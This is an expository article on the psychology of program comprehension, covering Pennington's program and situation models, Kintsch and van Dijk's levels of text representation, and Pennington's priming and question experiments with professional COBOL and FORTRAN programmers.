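# Program models and situation models: what people understand when they read code

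## What a reader of code has to understand

Program comprehension is working out what source code does and what it is for. Psychologists and software researchers have studied it since the 1970s, often by giving programmers unfamiliar code and asking them questions about it. Much of this research distinguishes between two kinds of understanding. A *program model* is a reader's mental representation of how the code is organised and in what order its operations run. A *situation model* is the reader's mental representation of what the code accomplishes and the things it deals with, such as client orders or bank balances.

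A very small program is enough to show how the two come apart. Pennington (1986), in *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, analysed a 15-line fragment in COBOL, a business programming language, before using it in her experiments on what programmers represent first. The fragment works through a list of clients and the quantity each of them ordered this month. It calculates the average order across all clients and the average across only those clients who ordered something, and it prints the second figure. In plainer notation, with the loop moved to the place where it runs, it comes to thirteen lines:

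```
 1  clients  = 0
 2  total    = 0
 3  inactive = 0
 4  read the first record
 5  while record.id is not 999999:
 6      clients = clients + 1
 7      total = total + record.quantity
 8      if record.quantity is 0: inactive = inactive + 1
 9      read the next record
10  active = clients - inactive
11  average_all = total / clients
12  average_active = total / active
13  print average_active
```

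The number 999999 belongs to a dummy record, called a trailer, which marks the end of the file and doesn't represent a client. If the file holds four clients who ordered 10, 0, 20 and 0 units, the loop runs four times and leaves `clients` at 4, `total` at 30 and `inactive` at 2. The program then prints 15, the average for the two active clients, rather than 7.5, the average for all four.

### Five kinds of information

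Pennington separated five kinds of information in a program like this one and gave a sample question for each.

*Detailed operations* are the actions of single statements. Does the total start at zero? Yes, and a glance at line 2 settles it.

*Control flow* is the order in which the statements run. The reader has to work through the loop to see that the count of clients excludes the last record in the file, the trailer. Line 9 reads a new record at the end of each pass, and line 5 tests that record before line 6 can count it. The loop therefore stops after line 9 reads the trailer, when the last real client has already been counted.

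*Data flow* is the way values pass from one variable to the next. For example, the number of clients affects the average for those who ordered, because `clients` goes into `active` on line 10 and `active` goes into `average_active` on line 12. Following the values also shows that line 11 computes `average_all` but no later line uses it, which is easy to miss when reading the code straight through.

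*State* is the set of conditions that hold at a given moment of execution. When the program finishes, does the record number have a particular known value? It must be 999999, because nothing else ends the loop. State also covers what the program does under each combination of conditions, and a small table is the natural way to write that down:

| Record just read | What the program does |
| --- | --- |
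| A client who ordered | Counts the client, adds the quantity, reads on |
| A client who ordered nothing | Counts the client, adds zero, counts the client as inactive, reads on |
| The trailer | Leaves the loop, computes the averages, prints one |

*Function* is what someone wrote the program, or a part of it, to achieve. One question about function is whether the program will compute an average, and it will compute two. The question looks trivial largely because of the variable names. If the variables were renamed `a` to `g`, every answer about operations, control flow, data flow and state would stay the same, but a reader who wants the function would have to notice that one quantity is a sum, that another is a count, and that the program divides the first by the second. Even then, the reader couldn't learn from the code that the sum is a sum of orders.

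### What each view hides

Pennington drew the same program as a tree of goals, a data flow diagram, a flowchart and a table of conditions and actions. In *Expert Programmer Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986), she compared such drawings to an architect's floor plan and exterior drawing of the same house. Each drawing specifies some relations between the parts, lets the viewer infer others and leaves the rest open.

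The tree of goals has the two averages and the printed result near the top. Under the average for ordering clients are three smaller jobs: count those clients, sum the orders, and divide. A manager would want this view, but it doesn't show how the program does each job. The program might go through the list once to count and again to sum, or do both in a single pass. The tree also doesn't show that the program finds the number of ordering clients by counting all clients and subtracting those who ordered nothing.

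A flowchart shows all of that but doesn't show the goals. The average for ordering clients depends on a total that is set to zero on line 2, increased on line 7 and divided on line 12. Those lines are in three different blocks, the set-up, the loop and the final calculation. Other lines with different jobs come between them, and a flowchart doesn't link the three. A reader who wants to know everything that happens to `clients` has to find lines 1, 6, 10 and 11.

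The data-flow diagram shows those connections explicitly, and they determine part of the order of execution, since a division cannot happen before both of its numbers exist. But the diagram doesn't show whether the loop counts a client before or after adding the quantity, which makes no difference here but would in other programs. The table of conditions is the quickest way to learn what happens to a client with no order, though it is poor at explaining why anyone would treat such a client separately.

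Pennington pointed out that ordinary instructions have the same problem, using spaghetti carbonara as her example. The goals are to make the pasta, make the sauce and mix them. The procedure is to start the water and grate the cheese while the noodles boil. The data flow is the path of an ingredient such as the cheese, which comes out of the refrigerator and is grated, after which half goes to the table and half into the egg mixture. A recipe writer cannot give all three equal prominence on one page, and Pennington thought that much of the uncertainty about the best way to write programs comes from the same trade-off. The reader has to reconstruct the relations that the programmer's layout does not make prominent.

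### Two readers of the same program

One reader might be able to work out by hand what the program will print for any order file. She knows that the trailer stays out of the count and that a zero quantity raises `inactive`, but she doesn't know what the printed number is for and can describe it only as a total divided by a difference. Another reader might know that the number is the typical size of an order among clients who bought something this month, but not know whether the program counts the last record.

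Shneiderman and Mayer (1979), in *Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior*, argued that a programmer can grasp what a program does without fully understanding its details, and can understand the details without recognising the overall pattern. Pennington found both types among experienced professionals who scored poorly on her comprehension tests. Some followed the listing closely but rarely asked why the program needed a given action. Others guessed the program's purpose from a variable name or a single action, and were often wrong.

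The gap matters most when the code contains a mistake. Suppose a programmer rearranges the loop so that it counts the trailer before stopping, and the trailer carries a quantity of zero. With the four clients above, `clients` becomes 5 and `inactive` becomes 3, but the difference is still 2 and the program still prints 15. The second reader, who checks the output against its purpose, finds nothing wrong. The first reader sees the extra count but cannot tell whether it does any harm. The extra count lowers `average_all` from 7.5 to 6, an error nobody will notice until someone asks for that figure in the report.

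In a month when no client orders anything, `active` is zero and line 12 tries to divide by it. The original program has this weakness too. To spot it, a reader has to connect an event in the business with a value in the code, and neither of the two readers is well placed to do that alone.

The first reader has what researchers call a program model, and the second has a situation model, though a thin one. *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* (von Mayrhauser and Vans, 1995) illustrates the step from one to the other with the line `pcboards = pcboards - sold`. The line subtracts one variable from another, which in the situation model means reducing the stock of circuit boards by the number sold.

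Some of the five kinds of information are hard to assign to one of the two models. In Wyrich's (2023) summary of the theory in *Source Code Comprehension*, control flow makes up the program model, while data flow and goals make up the situation model. Detailed operations fit most naturally with control flow. Pennington did not assign state to either model, and authors still differ on what the situation model includes.

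### Terms for how readers build an understanding

Both models are kinds of *mental model*. *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (Heinonen, Lehtelä and colleagues, 2022) describes a mental model as a person's internal representation of what something is and how it works. People use mental models to predict and explain, as the first reader does when she says what the program will print for a file she has never seen. A mental model can feel like understanding even when it is incomplete or wrong, so a reader's confidence is weak evidence of what the reader knows.

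Experienced readers know many *plans*, so they do not have to assemble everything from single statements. In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, Soloway and Ehrlich define plans as generic program fragments that represent stereotypic sequences of actions. One of the simplest is a counter, which sets a variable to zero and then adds one each time something occurs. Lines 1 and 6 form a counter, and so do lines 3 and 8. Lines 2 and 7 form a running total. The plan for an average contains a running total and a counter.

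A *beacon* is a feature of code that signals its purpose. The name `average_active` is a beacon, and so is a statement that swaps two values inside a loop, which suggests to an experienced programmer that the code sorts something.

*Bottom-up* comprehension starts from the statements and groups them into larger and larger units. A bottom-up reader of the order program might label lines 1 to 3 "set the counters to zero" and lines 5 to 9 "go through the file", and understand the averages last. Psychologists call replacing details with a single label *chunking*. *Top-down* comprehension starts from a guess about what the program does and looks for code that confirms it. A top-down reader sees a file of orders and the word "average", expects a sum and a division, and looks for them. That reader may work out the program's purpose within seconds and never study the loop test.

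### Reading code that someone else wrote

Programmers writing a program start with its purpose and produce lines to serve it, whereas people reading code usually have to work out the purpose from the lines. Pennington cited an estimate that professional programmers spent more than half their time changing and updating existing programs, and noted that other people had usually written those programs. Wyrich reports two field studies from the 2010s that measured time spent on comprehension itself. One classified the mouse and keyboard activity of 18 developers and attributed about 70 per cent of their time to understanding code. The other tracked 78 professionals at two companies in China and arrived at about 58 per cent. Software cannot observe understanding directly, so both figures depend on what the researchers chose to count, but by both measures understanding code takes up more of the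 working day than typing.

Maintainers in a hurry often settle for a partial understanding of code and may miss its purpose. Letovsky and Soloway (1986), in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, filmed six professionals as they added a command for restoring deleted records to a personnel database program of about 300 lines. One of them used the existing delete routine as his template and came to a line that added one to a count of changes. He read in the documentation that the variable held the number of changes made during the session, guessed that restoring a record was also a change, and copied the line. But the program used the count only to decide whether to save the database at the end of a session. Restoring a record undoes a change, so his routine should have subtracted one. His version would save the database more often than necessary. He understood what the line did but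 not what the count was for, because the code that used it was in another part of the program, which he was not looking at.

Reviewers, who read a proposed change before it joins the main body of code, face the same task with less time and usually without making the change themselves. AI systems now write much of the code that reviewers read. Some of it comes from coding agents, which write, run and revise code over many steps with little human input. Someone who asks an agent for the average order among clients who ordered knows what the program ought to do before seeing the code, whereas Pennington's programmers had to work out the purpose from the listing. But the code may do something other than what was requested. A reviewer who sees the name `average_active`, recognises the task and approves the change could describe the program's purpose correctly without having learned anything from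 the loop.

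## Levels of representation in theories of text comprehension

The distinction between a program model and a situation model comes from research on how people understand prose. In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Walter Kintsch and the linguist Teun van Dijk developed a theory in which a reader forms several representations of the same passage. Pennington later adapted their theory to code.

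### From propositions to gist

Kintsch and van Dijk's *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production* (1978) starts from the *proposition*, a unit of meaning made up of a predicate and the things it applies to, its arguments. "Nick bought a ticket" expresses a proposition with BUY as its predicate and Nick and the ticket as its arguments. If the next sentence is about the ticket's price, the two sentences are connected because both mention the ticket. The propositions and the connections among them make up the *microstructure* of the text.

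Working memory is too small for a whole text, so on this theory people read from left to right and take in a few propositions at a time. They keep some of the earlier ones in mind and check whether the new ones share an argument with them. If none do, they search the rest of what they have read, and if that fails they infer a proposition that connects the new ones to the earlier ones. These searches and inferences take effort, which is one reason some texts are harder to read than others.

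The *macrostructure* is the gist, a small set of higher-level units into which the reader groups the details. Kintsch and van Dijk gave three rules for getting from details to gist. Deletion drops a proposition that no later one depends on. Generalisation replaces several propositions with one about the class they belong to. Construction replaces a series of steps with the larger event they normally form, so that choosing goods, queuing and paying become "shopping". The kind of text and the reader's purpose also affect what the reader keeps.

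Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, call the microstructure and macrostructure together the *textbase*, which represents the meaning the text itself expresses. Someone with a good textbase can repeat or summarise a passage but may still understand it only shallowly. In their 1983 book *Strategies of Discourse Comprehension*, van Dijk and Kintsch therefore distinguished the textbase from surface memory, which holds the exact words and phrases, and from the *situation model*, which represents the events, people and things the text is about. The situation model draws heavily on what the reader already knows.

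### One passage at three levels

*Sentence Memory* (Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues, 1990) analysed a two-sentence story at all three levels. In the first sentence, Nick decides to go to the movies. The second is "He looked at the newspaper to see what was playing."

Surface memory holds the wording, including the fact that the second sentence begins with "He" rather than "Nick". According to Graesser and Zwaan, readers usually retain the exact wording of only the most recent clause. The textbase keeps the meaning and drops the wording. In slightly simplified notation, its main propositions are:

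```
DECIDE       (Nick, GO-TO)
GO-TO        (Nick, movies)
LOOK-AT      (Nick, newspaper)
SEE          (Nick, PLAYING)
PLAYING      (at the movies)
IN-ORDER-TO  (LOOK-AT, SEE)
```

Nick appears in four of the six, and this repetition does much of the work of holding the textbase together.

The situation model represents a trip to the cinema. Kintsch and colleagues assumed that readers organise it with a *script*, their knowledge of how a familiar event usually goes, which has slots for the person, the preparations and so on. Looking at the newspaper fills the preparation slot. The story never mentions that Nick wants to see a film or that newspapers print cinema listings, but a reader who didn't know these things would find the second sentence odd.

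Test sentences can match the story at some levels and differ from it at others:

| Test sentence | Same wording | Same propositions | Fits the situation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He looked at the newspaper | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nick studied the newspaper | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nick wanted to see a film | No | No | Yes |
| Nick went swimming | No | No | No |

### Experiments that separate the levels

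Zimny, who co-wrote *Sentence Memory*, had used this logic in an experiment. She wrote 18 stories of 150 to 200 words about familiar events and asked readers whether they had seen particular sentences before. One group answered immediately, and three others answered after 40 minutes, two days or four days. If readers accept original sentences more readily than paraphrases, they must remember the wording. If they accept paraphrases more readily than plausible inferences, they remember what the text actually stated. If they accept those inferences more readily than new sentences that merely suit the topic, they remember the situation.

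Memory for wording appeared only on the immediate test. Memory for the propositions was strong at first and weakened over time, but remained above zero after four days. Memory for the situation stayed high throughout. Kintsch and colleagues warned that these rates depend on the task, since other studies had found lasting memory for wording. The stories also followed scripts that every reader already knew. A person who remembered only that Nick went to the cinema could still accept "Nick wanted to see a film", so some of the apparent memory for the situation may be prior knowledge of the script.

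Schmalhofer and Glavanov (1986), in *Three Components of Understanding a Programmer's Manual*, ran three experiments, each with 64 students who had never seen the programming language LISP. The students read a 742-word introduction to LISP's data formats. Half expected to write a summary afterwards, and half expected to write and check LISP expressions. In the first experiment, the summary group took 407 seconds on average and spent the most time per word on the overview paragraphs. The programming group took 326 seconds and spent the most time per word on the paragraphs that introduced the basic LISP concepts.

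In the second experiment, everyone studied for nine minutes and then took a recognition test. One original sentence stated that PSY100 is a legal atom, LISP's term for a simple data item, and that it ends with a number. The paraphrase replaced "number" with "numeral". A third version stated that PSY100 begins with a letter, which changed the meaning but was still true in LISP. A fourth described PSY.100 as a legal atom, which is false because of the dot. Schmalhofer and Glavanov used *d′*, a statistic that is zero when people cannot tell two kinds of item apart, to measure how well students distinguished each version from the next.

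| Reading goal | Wording | Propositions | Situation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write a summary | −0.10 | 0.84 | 1.15 |
| Write and check LISP | 0.38 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

The summary group remembered more of what the manual stated, and the programming group was better at rejecting sentences that broke the rules of LISP. This is hard to explain if readers store only propositions and work out the rest when tested. In that case, students who concentrated on LISP details should have remembered propositions about those details better, but they remembered them worse.

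In the third experiment, participants worked on an unrelated text for 15 minutes before the test. Memory for wording disappeared. The programming group still remembered the situation better, but the groups no longer differed reliably in memory for propositions. When Schmalhofer and Glavanov analysed the two recognition experiments together, the effect of reading goal on the pattern of memory was only marginally significant. The evidence that the levels differ is therefore stronger than the evidence that a reader's goal changes their relative strength in memory.

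Perrig and Kintsch (1985), in *Propositional and situational representations of text*, distinguished remembering a text from being able to use its information. They wrote two descriptions of a fictitious town that contained equivalent information. The survey version described the town's layout in geographic terms, and the route version gave directions for driving through it. In their first experiment, readers recalled the texts quite well but had little ability to infer spatial relations that the texts did not state. Readers also verified statements faster and more accurately when these were in the same form as the description they had read. The way a text presents information may thus affect what readers can do with it.

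### How construction-integration works

These experiments don't explain how a reader gets from words to a coherent model. Kintsch's construction-integration model, published in 1988, simulates that process. Earlier theories had relied on schemas (organised background knowledge) to select the right interpretation from the start. Kintsch instead used crude rules that generate too much, and then a process that removes what does not fit.

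*Construction* begins by turning the words into propositions, which activate associated knowledge whether or not it is relevant. The reader then adds inferences that bridge gaps and propositions that express the gist. The last step, as Tapiero explains, assigns a strength to each connection in the resulting network. For example, if a sentence reports that a lot of money was lost when a masked gunman robbed a bank, construction produces one proposition in which the robber holds up a financial institution and another in which he holds up a riverbank.

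*Integration* spreads activation through the network until it settles. If **a** is the list of activation values and **C** is the table of connection strengths, each round computes

```
new a = (C × a) / (sum of the entries in C × a)
```

A toy network with three items shows the effect. The lost money and the robbed institution have a connection of strength 1 to each other, each item has a connection of strength 1 to itself, and the robbed riverbank connects to nothing else. All three start with a third of the activation. After one round the riverbank has a fifth, then a ninth, then a seventeenth, while the other two share the rest equally. The riverbank lost activation because nothing else in the sentence supported it, without any rule identifying it as the wrong meaning.

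The 1988 version represented only propositions. Kintsch and colleagues extended it to all three levels and built a 38-item network for the story about Nick. They connected surface and textbase items strongly, but only to their immediate neighbours, and let connections in the situation model reach up to three steps. Activation settled after seven rounds and was highest in the situation model. They then scored each test sentence by the activation it attracted from the story. The original sentence scored 347, the paraphrase 300, the inference about wanting to see a film 256 and the sentence about swimming 153, which is the right order.

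That success is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kintsch and colleagues found the connection strengths by trial and error. When they gave the situation model the short-range connections of the textbase, the fit became much worse. The simulation shows that a richly connected situation model would produce the observed pattern of memory, but they had to assume the rich connections. They acknowledged that the data probably did not determine the exact strengths.

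### Why prior knowledge matters more for the situation model

Kintsch and Rawson use the example of a passage about heart valves, which explains that blood flows from the atria down into the ventricles through openings that work like trapdoors. A reader can build the textbase by following the sentences closely and working out what the pronouns refer to. To build the situation model, the reader must also supply the layout of the heart, which has two halves, each with an upper and a lower chamber. Without that layout, a reader could report that the passage was about valves but could not work out how the heart functions.

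Readers also need knowledge to build a textbase, since they have to know the words and make small inferences. But the text supplies most of a textbase's content, whereas a situation model consists largely of information the text leaves out.

Kintsch and colleagues tested the idea with data that Schmalhofer and two co-workers had collected from 39 people reading short texts about LISP. Half had no programming experience. The others knew Pascal but not LISP, so they understood that a function takes an input and returns an output. At several moments while processing each sentence, readers judged whether it was true. The two groups performed almost identically on sentences taken directly from the text, reaching 93 and 94 per cent. On correct inferences, the people without programming experience tended to say yes early and then became less sure, while the Pascal programmers improved slowly and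 finished higher.

To simulate the inexperienced readers, Kintsch and colleagues set every connection in the situation model to zero. Without new tuning, the simulation reproduced both the fast start and the lower final performance on inferences.

The timing conflicts with Schmalhofer and Glavanov's third experiment, where situational information became available before propositional information. The tasks may explain the conflict, since a reader can reject PSY.100 on noticing the dot but has to reach the end of a sentence to judge whether an inference follows. Neither result supports a general rule about which level comes first.

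### Treating a program as a text

Pennington treated programs as texts partly because research on prose already had mature theories and methods. In *Object-Oriented Program Comprehension*, Burkhardt, Détienne and Wiedenbeck compare a single operation to a proposition, control flow to the links between propositions, and the program model as a whole to the textbase. They also carry over the assumption that readers build the textbase automatically, while the situation model is optional. Code differs from prose in at least four ways that bear on this comparison.

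Unlike a story, which only describes events, a program can be executed, so a reader of code has to know both what the statements are and what happens when they run. In text theory, events belong to the situation model. Yet Burkhardt and colleagues, following Pennington, put control flow in the program model, even though the third pass through a loop is an event that no line of the program describes separately.

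Pennington replies that programs should be compared with procedural instructions such as recipes, which people also carry out. Perrig and Kintsch also found the gap between recall and inference with driving directions, which are instructions of this kind. The comparison answers the objection that texts are never executed, but it does not settle which of the two models a reader's picture of the execution belongs to. This seems the most serious weakness in applying theories of text comprehension to code, because it affects the boundary between the models.

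People read code in varying orders. In Pennington's original COBOL listing, someone reading down the page reaches the statements that calculate averages before the ones that count the clients and add up the orders for those averages. Programmers who are modifying code also tend to read only the parts they think relevant, according to studies that Burkhardt and colleagues review. In Kintsch and van Dijk's theory, readers may look back for a missing connection, but they don't jump ahead, as a programmer might to find the definition of a routine. The way people read code therefore undermines the theory's account of processing in cycles, but it does little harm to the distinction between levels of representation, which concerns what readers end up with.

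Some rules for finding the gist of a text also transfer to programs better than others. If we substitute dependence between values for dependence between propositions, the deletion rule would sensibly remove the unused `average_all` from the order program, but it would also remove the final print statement, because no later line depends on it. Construction works better, because a reader can replace the lines that set and increase `clients` with "count the clients". For larger programs, Burkhardt, Détienne and Wiedenbeck's *Mental Representations Constructed by Experts and Novices in Object-Oriented Program Comprehension* adds whole routines to the program model as its macrostructure, a level that Pennington's account of short programs left out.

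**Code has an exact meaning that doesn't depend on the reader.** Kintsch and van Dijk assumed that writers leave out what readers can supply, so a reader who fills a gap sensibly usually recovers what the writer meant. A reader of the order program may assume just as sensibly that the count excludes the trailer record, but the assumption doesn't affect what the program does. Kintsch (2005), in *An Overview of Top-Down and Bottom-Up Effects in Comprehension*, notes that people at first interpret ambiguous material to fit an active schema. Someone who reads code this way could miss the one detail that is wrong.

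This is consistent with the claim that readers form two kinds of model. It also helps researchers, who can check an answer about control flow by running the program. But it means that a coherent model is weaker evidence of understanding for code than for a story.

Some programs describe no outside situation. The order program is about clients, but it is hard to see what a situation model would contain for a routine that sorts any list it receives. A defender of situation models can point to Schmalhofer and Glavanov, whose "situation" consisted only of the rules of LISP. Burkhardt and colleagues similarly include computing objects, such as text strings, in the situation model when representing the problem requires them.

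This keeps the term usable but makes the line between the two models partly a matter of definition, because if the inside of a computer can be the situation, the order in which statements run could count as part of it. Prose researchers had a similar problem. Kintsch and colleagues admitted that for most texts they had no clear idea what situation model readers would form, which is why experiments kept using maps and scripts. Kintsch and Rawson do not claim that the levels are separate stores in memory. The distinction transfers most safely from prose to code for programs like Pennington's, where clients and orders exist outside the code and a researcher can ask about them without mentioning a variable.

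## Pennington's experiments on what programmers represent first

Kintsch and van Dijk's theory implies that people reading a program group its details into larger units, but it doesn't specify what those units are. Experienced programmers know at least two ways of dividing up the same code. Pennington ran two experiments with professional programmers, published in *Cognitive Psychology* in 1987, to find out which of these ways organises a reader's memory of a program.

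### Two ways to group the same lines

According to the control-flow hypothesis, which Pennington called the text-structure view, readers divide a program into units based on how it runs. Programmers can build almost any program from three kinds of unit. A sequence runs one statement after another, a loop repeats statements until some condition holds, and a conditional chooses between alternatives. The order program consists of a set-up sequence (lines 1 to 4), a loop (lines 5 to 9) and a sequence of calculations (lines 10 to 13). Small units can fit inside larger ones, as the conditional on line 8 fits inside the loop. A reader who works this way reads bottom-up and learns what the program is for only after combining the units.

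Structured programming restricts programmers to these three kinds of unit. Its advocates had argued since the early 1970s that programs written this way are easier to understand because they match how programmers mentally organise code.

According to the plan hypothesis, readers recognise stock patterns called plans, such as a running total, and remember the program as a set of them. Programmers may know hundreds or thousands of plans. A reader who sees part of a plan guesses the rest, then either looks for the missing lines or assumes they are there. Each plan is a standard way of achieving some goal, so a reader who recognises the plan also knows what the lines are for.

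Earlier studies had found support for both hypotheses without deciding between them. In one recall study, experts, unlike novices, most often remembered the lines that mark the boundaries of control-flow units. But a line that opens a loop can also remind an expert of a plan, so the result fits either view. Soloway and his colleagues had shown that programmers fill in a missing line with the one a plan requires. This is good evidence that programmers know plans, but they might not use them to remember a program they have just read.

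Pennington needed lines on which the two hypotheses disagree. Line 2 of the order program, `total = 0`, is one of them:

| Other line | In the same control-flow unit as line 2? | In the same plan as line 2? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4: `read the first record` | Yes, the set-up sequence | No |
| 7: `total = total + record.quantity` | No, it is in the loop | Yes, the running total |

Line 2 should be closer in memory to line 4 than to line 7 if control flow organises memory, and closer to line 7 if plans do.

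The hypotheses also differ on which questions readers should find easy. Under the control-flow hypothesis, readers should do best on detailed operations and the order of execution, and worse on data flow and function, which require them to connect lines in different units. Under the plan hypothesis, function should be easiest, followed by data flow and then detailed operations. Neither hypothesis predicts good answers about state. Pennington originally expected readers to do best on function and data flow.

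### Measuring distance in memory

Psychologists can estimate how close two items are in someone's memory by timing the answers in a recognition test that shows items one at a time. Recognising one item activates others stored near it, so people recognise the next item faster if it is a close neighbour. This effect is called *priming*; the earlier item is the prime and the later one is the target. In the test on the order program, some programmers saw line 2 immediately after line 4, and others saw it immediately after line 7. The test compared how quickly the two groups recognised line 2.

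Pennington recruited 80 professional programmers in the Chicago area, with an average of about ten years of professional experience. Half worked mainly in COBOL and half in FORTRAN, a language common in science and engineering. Each studied eight 15-line segments in their own language. Pennington adapted segments from programs in use at local computer installations, and she included the order program because many earlier studies had used it.

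The programmers studied each segment on a screen for three 90-second periods. After each period they answered yes-or-no questions about the code. After the first two they also typed as many lines as they could remember, and after the third they took the recognition test. Pennington told them to try to understand the code rather than memorise it, and she put the questions before the memory tests to discourage them from rehearsing the text.

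The recognition test contained 15 lines from the segment and seven false ones. The false lines used the segment's variable names but joined them with an operation that had not connected them in the code, so programmers could not reject a line just because the names were unfamiliar. Every programmer saw some targets after a control-flow prime and others after a plan prime, with the pairing reversed for half the programmers in each language.

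Lines can be close in memory for reasons unrelated to either hypothesis. Lines 2 and 7 share the variable `total`, which might be enough to link them. In the COBOL listing, the first read statement is two lines below the target and the addition is eleven lines below, which might favour the read statement. Pennington could not remove these differences from every example, so she balanced them over all 32 targets, along with similarity of syntax and whether the prime came before or after the target in the program.

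### A small advantage for control flow

The programmers recognised a target 105 milliseconds faster, on average, after a control-flow prime than after a plan prime. Among the quarter with the best comprehension scores, the advantage was 237 milliseconds, so grouping code by control flow is unlikely to be a habit of weak readers.

The result is less secure than Pennington's summary of it ("strongly supports") suggests. An analysis by participant, which tests whether the advantage would hold for other programmers, was statistically significant (p < 0.04). An analysis by item, which tests whether it would hold for other lines of code, narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p < 0.06), and so did the item analysis for the best readers. Pennington also showed some targets twice, once after each kind of prime, to compare one person's responses to the same line. The difference was in the same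 direction but wasn't reliable.

The advantage is also small compared with other differences in the data, at about 4 per cent of a typical response time of two and a half seconds. Pennington had divided the targets arbitrarily into two sets, and one set took about 260 milliseconds longer to recognise than the other. One group of COBOL programmers, who got the slow set with control-flow primes, was about 300 milliseconds slower after those primes. The advantage appears only when the groups are averaged, which cancels out the difference between the sets. Averaging is legitimate in a balanced design, but this dependence on it means that the case for control flow needs evidence besides priming.

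Pennington acknowledged that the lines might have been related in some other way that she had not thought to balance, and that this might have caused the priming. But she argued that any such relation would also have to explain how the programmers answered her questions.

### Purpose was the hardest thing to get right

The 48 questions, six for each segment, covered the five kinds of information in Pennington's analysis. The time column below shows response times for correct answers to true statements. Times are in standard deviations, adjusted for each person's usual speed and the length of the question, so a lower number means a quicker answer.

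| Kind of question | Wrong answers | Adjusted time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed operations | 15% | −0.33 |
| Control flow | 21% | −0.16 |
| Data flow | 28% | −0.05 |
| State | 30% | +0.06 |
| Function | 34% | −0.11 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent wrong answers, so an error rate of 34 per cent for function is poor. The programmers were professionals, and they had studied each segment, only 15 lines long, for at least 90 seconds before answering questions about it. The order of difficulty is close to what the control-flow hypothesis predicts and nearly the reverse of what the plan hypothesis predicts. Unlike the priming result, the differences in error rates were significant both by participant and by item.

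However, programmers who answered a function question correctly did so fairly quickly, faster than they answered data flow questions. Pennington concluded that some programmers had already stored the program's function, and that the others had difficulty working it out when she asked.

She also took the results as evidence against a popular analogy between programmers and chess players. Chess masters recognise many specific patterns very quickly, whereas the patterns programmers recognised quickly seemed to be few and general. Keywords in the code marked where these patterns began. Plans might still help later, or in answering questions, but they did not seem to organise programmers' memory of the code.

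The averages don't show that results differed by language. Good (1999), in *Programming Paradigms, Information Types and Graphical Representations*, notes that the COBOL programmers made fewer errors on data flow than on control flow. The FORTRAN programmers found control flow easier than function, and function easier than data flow. The COBOL programmers were half of Pennington's participants, so their results are evidence against the idea that readers of any program naturally begin with control flow.

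Pennington considered several explanations. The two groups differed in education and college subject, but neither was related to how well people understood the code. The COBOL programmers did worse overall, so they might have been at an earlier stage of the same process. Like the COBOL group, the poorest readers in both languages had particular trouble with function, while the best readers in both did relatively well on it. This pattern supports the explanation, but the statistical evidence for it was marginal.

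Pennington's other explanation was the layout of the code. The FORTRAN version of the order program has the loop where it runs, whereas the COBOL version has it at the bottom of the listing. The COBOL layout could make control flow harder to follow and, if readers need control flow to work out function, make function harder to understand too. She called the idea tentative because COBOL and FORTRAN differ in many other ways. The difference between the languages was also reliable by participant but not by item, so it may depend on the questions she asked.

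Study One gives only indirect evidence about what programmers represent *first*. Pennington gave the recognition test once per segment, after all the studying was over, and it had too few questions to compare answers from the early and late study periods. She inferred the order from how easy the questions were: everyone found some information easy, while mainly the best readers could answer questions about function. The inference is reasonable, but a fact can be easy to remember without having been learned early. A programmer might guess in the first ten seconds that a segment computes an average, then spend four minutes on the loop and remember the loop better.

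### Forty-five minutes with a real program

Programmers don't usually read 15 lines of code without comments or context, and repeated memory tests may change how they read them. For Study Two, Pennington invited back 40 of the 80 programmers, 20 from each language, choosing those with the best and poorest comprehension scores. They read a 200-line program that a Chicago firm used in designing industrial plants. The program tracked the space reserved for wiring in a building and the cables that would go in it. An introductory comment explained this, but the program had little other documentation.

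The programmers were told that a colleague was about to go on holiday and had left them an urgent modification. They had 45 minutes to study the program before learning what the change was. They could scroll, jump from place to place and split the screen to see two parts at once, and half of them talked aloud as they worked. They then wrote a summary of the program and answered 20 questions without being able to see it. After that, they had up to 30 minutes to make the modification, which required an additional output file and a list of exceptions. Finally, they wrote another summary and answered 20 more questions.

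After the 45 minutes of study, control flow was again the easiest subject, with data flow close behind. Function and state were clearly harder. This fits the control-flow hypothesis better than the plan hypothesis, though not perfectly. Both hypotheses pair data flow with function, because a reader has to connect distant lines to understand either, yet the programmers did well on data flow and badly on function.

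Pennington asked the programmers to explain their answers and used the explanations to correct for guessing. After this correction, the better readers got about 40 per cent of the answers wrong and the poorer readers about 60 per cent. People who had done well on 15-line segments also did well on this test, so the shorter test had measured more than skill at reading short segments.

The summaries support the same conclusion. Pennington classified 57 per cent of their statements as procedural, 30 per cent as data flow and 13 per cent as function. One programmer wrote that "after this, the program will read in the cable file" and then described the comparisons it made. Another wrote that "the program is computing area for cable accesses throughout a building". Statements about procedure mostly used the vocabulary of programs, such as files and searches, while those about function mostly used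 the vocabulary of buildings, such as cables and space.

A mostly procedural summary may still come from someone who fully understands the program's purpose, because a writer can state the purpose in one sentence and need ten more to explain how the program works. The better and poorer readers made similar proportions of procedural and functional statements, but the better readers were more specific. Thirty per cent of the poorer readers' statements were vague, such as "this program reads and writes a lot of files", compared with 14 per cent of the better readers' statements.

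After the modification, the pattern of errors reversed. The programmers made the fewest mistakes on data flow and function and more on control flow. The reversal was stronger among those who talked aloud, although they were about as accurate overall as those who worked silently. The reversal did not depend on the language or on whether someone was a better or poorer reader.

### The program and the building

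The recordings of the programmers who talked aloud let Pennington look for what the best readers did differently. Experience could not fully explain the difference, because everyone in the study had plenty of it. In her final report on the project, Pennington distinguished the *program world*, in which instructions change values in a certain order, from the *domain world*, in which cables take up space in a building.

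The best readers tended to think about both the program and its domain, using each to check their understanding of the other. Pennington called this *cross-referencing*. After working out a procedure, they translated it into domain terms, and if the translation made no sense, they went back to find their mistake. They also used what they believed about the building to predict what the program should contain, then checked whether it did.

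Suppose a reader works out that some lines add up a list of numbers and compare the sum with another number. In the building, the list might be the sizes of the cables that pass through an opening, and the other number might be the size of the opening. If so, the program should do something when the cables don't fit, which gives the reader a reason to look for that step that the sum alone would not. If the reader can't find it, either the interpretation is wrong or the program is incomplete.

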